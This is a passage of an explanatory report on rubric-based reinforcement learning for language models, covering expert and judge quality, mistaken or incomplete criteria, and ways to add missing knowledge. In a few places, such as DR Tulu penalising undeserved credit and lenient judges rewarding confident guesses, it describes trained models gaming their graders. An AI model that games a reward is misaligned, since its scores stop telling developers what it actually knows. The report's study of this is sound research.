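Human authors can raise the standard too. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria per task and adjusted the difficulty so that strong models often fell short. On the paper's public benchmark, the best model met every criterion in only 40.4% of tasks. The experts also read several models' answers before writing any criteria, to work out what the user wanted. Reading answers could also keep the authors' initial knowledge from being a fixed limit, because an author who finds an unfamiliar claim can look it up and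 add a criterion for it.

Experts may also recognise more than they can write down. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a test with answers constructed at three levels of quality. Attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking when they compared two answers at a time, but only 0.15 when they scored the answers with a rubric. The rubrics came from an existing benchmark, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. If the result holds more widely, a model trained on a rubric may fall well short of what the rubric's authors could recognise as a good answer.

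### Models that outscore physicians

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that physicians helped design. This suggests that a model can do better than the people who write the criteria. Physicians had still been able to improve answers from the models of September 2024.

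OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a harder test from 2026, covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians can search medical sources, so some of its 15-point lead over physicians may come from looking things up. The 4.4-point lead of GPT-5.4 on its own is better evidence about what is in the model's weights. Even that lead may partly reflect how physicians write, because a short answer can lose credit for leaving out something the physician knew.

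OpenAI's next comparison, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), used human graders. Physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' answers on every quality it assessed, including accuracy and completeness. OpenAI ran this test on its own product, but the result doesn't depend on a judge model or on a list of points to cover.

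The panel could recognise answers that were better than those other physicians had written, which supports the view that graders don't need to be able to write the best answer themselves. That result doesn't show that the model knew any medicine that physicians as a group didn't. OpenAI's health work draws on more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties, who together know far more than any one of them would put into an answer. A correct fact also earns no credit under a rubric if none of its authors thought of it.

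These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the models differ at every stage of training. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating it. Qwen3-32B was trained on 4,000 HealthBench questions, judging its own answers against physicians' rubrics. The table shows scores on the hard part of HealthBench, judged by GPT-4.1.

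| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 14.7% |
| Trained with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as judge | 44.6% |
| Trained with itself as judge | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2% |

No stronger model took part in this training, so almost all of the medical content must have come from Qwen3-32B, and the physicians' criteria selected from it. The comparison with GPT-5 makes the trained model look better than it is, because it had been trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmark. Its answers also became longer and less clear, so part of the 35-point gain probably came from covering more material.

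Training the model directly on expert answers worked much worse. In a test with a different judge and reasoning turned off, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the ideal answers supplied with HealthBench lowered its score from 19.9% to 0.04%. A model is unlikely to lose nearly all its medical knowledge in 200 training steps, so the fine-tuning probably damaged the way it answered.

### What the judge needs to know

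A judge can have less knowledge than the model it grades if the criterion contains the answer. The judge needs only careful reading to apply "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", but would need knowledge of the dose to apply "gives the correct dose". For this reason, Mehta and colleagues advise rubric authors to put the answer into every factual criterion.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how small a judge can be. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of a model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict whether an answer met a criterion. Training with this judge raised another model's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643, while training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised it to 0.594.

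A model that small probably encodes little advanced science, so much of the expertise must have been in the criteria. But the classifier had also learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, so this isn't a clear example of a weak supervisor training a stronger model.

Judges select the better answer much more often when humans write the rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges chose between two answers. On safety questions, they were right 25–30% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and more than 90% of the time with human-written ones. Across all subjects, accuracy with human-written rubrics levelled off at about 85%, partly because the judges misapplied correct criteria.

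A judge's own knowledge may also override what the rubric's authors wrote. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped out reference answers and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead of the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched that knowledge. A judge that relies on its own knowledge could protect a model from an author's mistake, but it could also stop an author from introducing a new treatment guideline if the judge learned the old one in pretraining.

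In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the judging. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof went beyond what any grader knew, but a computer could check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof doesn't show which stage of Claude's training supplied the ability.

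### Mistaken criteria

A mistaken criterion can train a model away from correct knowledge it already has. Suppose the sodium bicarbonate rubric had wrongly given credit for 780 mEq, and six of eight answers correctly recommended 150 mEq while the other two recommended 780. If the criterion were worth 5 of 16 points and the answers were otherwise equal, the two wrong answers would each get an advantage of +0.23 and the six correct ones would each get −0.08. Repeated updates could make the dangerous dose the model's usual answer.

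A model rewarded for giving a wrong dose might still have the correct one in its weights. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the sign of every criterion, their model's HealthBench score collapsed but its exam score barely changed. However, that training mostly affected general habits, and repeatedly rewarding one wrong dose could do more damage to a model's recall of the correct one.

It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) checked the criteria of HealthBench Professional for faults using a model, which flagged 65.4% of them as misaligned or rigid. The share that is medically wrong may be lower, because a rigid criterion may only reject a valid alternative. But in training, that has the same effect as a mistake, since the model being trained learns to stop offering the alternative.

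A rubric's authors can keep a model well below any upper limit set by pretraining if their criteria are mistaken, but that doesn't refute the claim that pretraining sets one.

### Facts that the rubric leaves out

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rubric misses. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert a single medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug conflict. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

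The team then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric. Ties were the most common result on all three medical benchmarks. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored the same as the safe one.

Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting each tie as half. HealthBench scored 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. If 60% of pairs tied, for example, a score of 0.6 would mean that the original scored higher in 30% of pairs and the altered answer in 10%.

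Rubrics worked better when they named the fact being checked. On a separate set of correct and false medical answers, highly specific rubrics scored 0.792 on the hardest pairs. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered the score to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that the benchmarks' rubrics detected least well, probably because rubric authors can't predict every number an answer might contain.

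In training, a tie means that the true and false versions of a statement earn the same reward, so facts the rubric's authors don't know or don't think to include get no direct support. Better recall may still carry over to those facts, as it did to facts outside the training set in the experiments with factual questions.

Rubric training may show the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the criteria, the model still made about 70% of the HealthBench gain it made with all of them. But the remaining criteria may have rewarded the same habits as the deleted ones. A better test would delete only criteria about specific facts and check whether the model states those facts more often.

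Carry-over can also be harmful. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became more complete but less accurate, even with a strong judge.

### Claims the judge cannot check

When a criterion doesn't contain the answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. This can teach a model to sound certain.

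Suppose the model is right about a dose 30% of the time and the judge accepts every correct dose. The model can state a dose, or it can express uncertainty and refer the patient to a pharmacist, which earns half credit.

| Wrong doses the judge accepts | Average credit for stating a dose | Credit for admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The model's knowledge and the rubric are the same with both judges. The model learns to guess under the lenient judge, although it is wrong 70% of the time, and to admit uncertainty under the careful one.

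The judge can answer the question first and then use its answer as a reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this makes judges much better at spotting wrong answers when they know the right one, but they do worse than without a reference when their own answer is wrong, because they may reject correct answers that disagree with it.

Giving the judge outside information avoids some of this problem. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge sees a source passage that the model being trained doesn't, so the judge can check claims it couldn't verify from memory. Farrow and colleagues searched for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that their rubrics had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, though some of those claims may have been wrong. Used as a reward, this check could discourage many correct statements.

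The choice of judge affects the result even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges and found that the final scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge. Another method did better than any single judge on both HealthBench and the GPQA-Diamond science exam. It gave more weight to confident judges and dropped answers on which the judges disagreed.

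### Limits on content and limits on selection

A model can't earn credit for a fact it never states, however good the rubric is. This is the main limit on what facts reinforcement learning can teach, and it means that facts that are hard to guess depend on pretraining. If the model can narrow a fact down to a few possibilities, correct criteria can teach it which one is right.

The other limits concern which answers get rewarded. A rubric may omit a fact, reward a mistake or stop distinguishing between good answers, and a judge may misapply it. Better rubric authors and judges can reduce all these problems without adding knowledge to the model. These problems matter because a model may know a fact and still fail to use it, or abandon it for a worse answer that scores higher.

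Which limit a model reaches first depends on the model and the subject. In the *RuACT* run, even a model with 4 billion parameters fully met 36% of the criteria. It completely failed 25%, but later learned to meet some of those. A larger model would probably meet more of the criteria from the start, so on common medical questions the rubric is likely to become the limit first. In a specialty with little public text, the model may lack the knowledge to satisfy the rubric.

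## Finding the limit in practice and supplying missing knowledge

When a rubric-trained model stops improving, a developer can't tell from its average score whether the cause is the model, the rubric or the judge. Each cause needs a different fix, so the developer should look at individual failed criteria before choosing a fix.

### Sorting the failed criteria

The developer first needs to list the criteria that the model still fails on questions outside the training set. The training judge shouldn't compile this list alone, because the model has learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. A specialist or a stronger judge should mark the same answers, and the list should include any criterion that most answers fail according to either marker.

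Suppose a medical model has 100 such criteria (the counts are invented) and writes eight answers to each question. On 14 criteria, the training judge credits all eight answers, although the specialist finds the advice too vague. These criteria are saturated, so they no longer affect training. On another 11, the specialist finds the required content in answers that the judge rejected, perhaps because the dose appears in different units. On the remaining 75, the judge and the specialist agree that the answers fall short.

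The developer then samples the base model 256 times on each of the 75, letting it reason before it answers. That makes up to 19,200 answers, or fewer if several criteria belong to the same question. Sampling the trained model too is useful, because if the base model produces something that the trained model no longer does, training has probably suppressed it, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint may work better.

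A strong judge can search these answers for the required content, but a person should read every success it reports. If the judge wrongly credits 1% of answers, it will credit at least one of the 256 answers for 92% of criteria, even if the model never produces the content. Suppose that after this check, the base model has met 41 of the 75 criteria at least once. It may still be able to meet a few of the other 34, because even 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

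For these 34, the developer samples again with a hint that names the topic without giving the answer. The hint could be "Check whether the patient's medicines interact", but not the criterion itself, "warns against taking clarithromycin with simvastatin", because the model could copy it. Hints like this can make a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues asked Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about medical codes, it failed 29% of the questions in all three attempts. That share fell to 6% when they told it to go through the hierarchy of codes first.

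A hint can also lead the model to guess. A model that must give a dose will give some number, and the right one is good evidence of knowledge only if it appears more often than other plausible doses. For facts from a published guideline, the developer can borrow a stricter test from Calderon and colleagues by showing the model the guideline up to the point where the fact appears. If the model usually continues correctly, it probably has the fact.

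In the example, the hints bring out the required content for 13 of the 34 criteria and fail for 21.

| Result | Criteria (invented) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely produced | 41 | More reinforcement learning on similar questions |
| Never produced, except with a hint | 13 | Temporary hints during training, or a better prompt |
| Never produced, even with a hint | 21 | New knowledge |
| Produced but not credited | 11 | A better judge or clearer criteria |
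| Already saturated | 14 | Stricter or more detailed criteria |

Grouping criteria that test the same ability also helps, since one failed criterion is weak evidence of a general weakness. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,443 finance and legal criteria. They had a language model describe the ability behind each criterion and arranged the descriptions in a tree. They then looked for branches where the model being tested often failed, ignoring any with 30 or fewer criteria. For each weak branch, they generated new questions, had a stronger model answer them, and fine-tuned the weaker model on the answers.

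With about 1,000 training examples per run, *CRAFT* gave the best average on separate finance tests for all four models, and on legal tests for three of the four. The comparison methods selected weak areas by whole questions or chose examples at random. But a low pass rate doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or rarely uses it, and *CRAFT* applies the same remedy to both. Sampling the model repeatedly on the weak branches would distinguish the two cases.

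### Remedies that don't require new knowledge

For the 41 rarely produced criteria, further reinforcement learning should concentrate on questions that the model usually fails but sometimes gets right. The developer should estimate the number of successful groups before paying for a run. The developer should also repeat the selection as the model improves, because it may begin to answer questions that it previously could not.

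Methods such as RISE-RL, which adds missed criteria to the prompt early in training, suit the 13 criteria that need a hint. To decide when to remove the hints, Hou and colleagues do a preliminary run and track how much better the model scores with the hints than without them. They then remove the hints at about the point where this gap levels off. If the hints last for 60 of 300 steps, the model writes 20% more answers than in ordinary training.

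Fixing the 11 uncredited criteria requires changing the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one system that replaces a general-purpose judge with one fine-tuned on human marks. Another, DR Tulu, writes new penalties during training when the model finds ways to earn undeserved credit.

When criteria are saturated, the rubric has to become more demanding. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs its rubric generator to avoid criteria that every answer will soon meet, and lets the judge mark a criterion as partly met. According to *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), DR Tulu updates its criteria using newly retrieved evidence and comparisons between answers. The retrieved evidence could add facts that the rubric's original writers didn't know, but the model would still have to produce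 them to earn the reward.

That leaves the 21 criteria that the model never met, even with a hint.

### More pretraining

Further pretraining can add knowledge directly, and it may also make later reinforcement learning more effective. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect in chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on example lines of play. They then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward only if every move was correct.

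Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results approximately followed this formula:

score = level set by pretraining + slope × log10(reinforcement learning compute ÷ reference compute)

The level depends on the pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen games better. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, ranking the models by this loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their scores after reinforcement learning, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, was steeper for models pretrained on more games.

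Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model tested. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

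Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and applied the same later training to checkpoints saved during that run. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster during reinforcement learning. The two results are good evidence that a weak base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, although the mathematics result comes from a single pretraining run. Neither experiment tested isolated facts such as doses.

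Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested factual knowledge more directly in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued pretraining six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, then asked the models about news events from before and after the cutoff. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the six models.

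| | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| True/false questions | +5.4 points | +4.6 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | +0.5 points | +4.1 points |

The true/false scores are poor evidence of new knowledge because they rose about as much for old events as for new ones. The models may have become better at answering true/false questions, or learned older facts from pages the crawler had collected again. The multiple-choice gain is more convincing because it came almost entirely from questions about new events.

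A four-point gain is modest, but the test was hard because only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the main training set. The models mostly had to learn about the events from other pages. A developer who needs 21 particular facts can instead choose text that states them.

The average also hides losses on individual questions. On multiple-choice questions about new events, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model's answers changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 6.0%. Anyone adding medical text should therefore retest the model on questions it previously answered correctly.

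How the text presents a fact also matters. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) notes that training on raw documents often produces shallow memorisation that the model can't use to answer questions. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding question-and-answer pairs during pretraining helped models recall other facts, while adding them during instruction tuning did not. Developers of specialist models differ widely in how much continued pretraining they use. The science model Intern-S1 had 5 trillion tokens of it, whereas Google's MedGemma had none on text.

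### Mid-training before reinforcement learning

Mid-training is further next-word training on selected text, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025, presented at ICML 2026) studied it with 100-million-parameter models and artificial arithmetic problems.

Their program generates a network of quantities that depend on each other, then turns it into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

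The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems harder than those in pretraining. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems the team used for training. This could explain why Yue and colleagues found little new coverage in mathematics, which already appears heavily in pretraining data.

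Another experiment is closer to the problem of a rare medical specialty. The team varied how much of the pretraining text used a second kind of story, always with only two operations, then applied reinforcement learning to both kinds with up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the second kind when it made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. At 1%, the model could learn to solve even 20-operation problems of the second kind, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

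A small amount of basic material can therefore make later reinforcement learning work, but 1% is not a target for real models. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, it would be 150 billion, more than has ever been written in many specialties. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

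To test mid-training, Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed compute budget between next-word training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that difficulty, but spending 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

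For the hypothetical medical model, this suggests first training it on text about the 21 missing facts, then resuming rubric training so that it learns to use them. The arithmetic experiments support that order only indirectly, because they tested skills rather than facts.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

A cheaper option is to fine-tune the model on questions and answers that state the missing facts, but this can damage its existing knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sampled the model's answers with ten different prompts per question and classified a fact as unknown if it appeared in none of the answers. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

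The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share learned − 8.3 × unknown share learned

Each share is a fraction of the whole training set. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, dropping to about 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half.

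The damage was much greater when all the training facts were unknown. If training stopped early, the model still answered 95.6% of the questions it had known most reliably, but after 50 passes through the data, it answered 55.8%. Stopping early avoids most of this loss but leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of this trade-off. The team fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it about 95% of the new facts but lowered its score on known facts outside the training set by about 15 points. The team then froze a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts and penalised the model when its word probabilities moved away from the copy's. This reduced the drop to about 2 points, and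 the model learned almost as many new facts.

The cause seems to be confusion between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about places. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points when the facts used a million place names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 points when they used a million random codes instead. Medical models could have the same problem, because new drugs often have names that resemble older ones, but the team tested the effect of similar names only for places.

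These experiments tested new facts with the same questions the model had trained on. A model that can recite a dose in answer to one question may still leave it out of its advice to a patient. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on questions and answers can improve a score by teaching the answer format or a shortcut. The developer should therefore test each added fact with reworded questions and in a full answer graded against a rubric.

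### Looking facts up

Some facts don't need to be in the weights, because the model can search a collection of documents when it answers. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model with a large external collection matched models with more parameters. Search is probably the best remedy for facts that change, such as dosing guidelines, because the developer can update the documents without retraining the model. If 8 of the 21 missing criteria concern such guidelines, a search tool could supply the facts for all 8.

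Search helps only if the model uses it. *From Memorization to Absorption* points out that a model with partial knowledge may fail to detect that it needs to look something up and give a confident wrong answer instead. Reinforcement learning could help, because a rubric can reward checking a source. The translation experiments by Šnajdr and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses reference material.

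### When distillation helps

Training on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, is another way to supply missing knowledge. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened coverage in mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested.

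Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested recall of medical codes. The table shows the percentage of questions that four versions of Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly, scoring the most common of each version's three answers to a question.

| Version | Answer only | With free reasoning | Told to follow the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
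| Instruction-tuned | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning model | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues compared the distilled model with its base, and the distilled model also beats its base in this table. It scores below only the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions, although Zhang and colleagues report that distilled models sometimes scored below their base too. Part of the distilled model's lead may come from following the question format. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the base model's 22.1% suggests that it often failed to answer properly.

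How much the student learns from the teacher's answers also depends on the subject. A worked solution in mathematics demonstrates a method that the student can reuse on other problems, whereas a worked answer about one medical code gives facts about that code and its neighbours but little information about the thousands of others. If the teacher's answers are mostly about mathematics, the student could improve a great deal at mathematics and learn almost no medicine.

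The student may also copy how the teacher writes without learning how to retrieve facts from its own weights. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers from the distilled model. In 80% of them, the model used self-correcting phrases such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. A fact can therefore remain in the weights while the student becomes no better at retrieving it. But the released models also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap between the distilled and reasoning versions doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

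Distillation can lower exam scores even when the training answers cover the right subject. Hou and colleagues compared rubric training with fine-tuning on high-quality answers and with a form of distillation in which a larger Qwen3 model guides the student's own answers word by word.

| | Qwen3-4B on MedQA | Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.8 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning on high-quality answers | 59.8 | 39.9 |
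| Distillation from a larger model | 61.6 | 48.8 |
| Training on rubric scores | 68.4 | 56.0 |

The larger Qwen3 model gained slightly on MedQA from both forms of imitation, so the harm isn't universal. Researchers could see which facts a distilled model has gained by testing it separately on facts that appeared in its teacher's outputs and facts that didn't.

A developer considering distillation for the 21 missing criteria should first sample the teacher on them, because the teacher can only pass on the facts it produces. A specialist should check those facts before the student trains on them.
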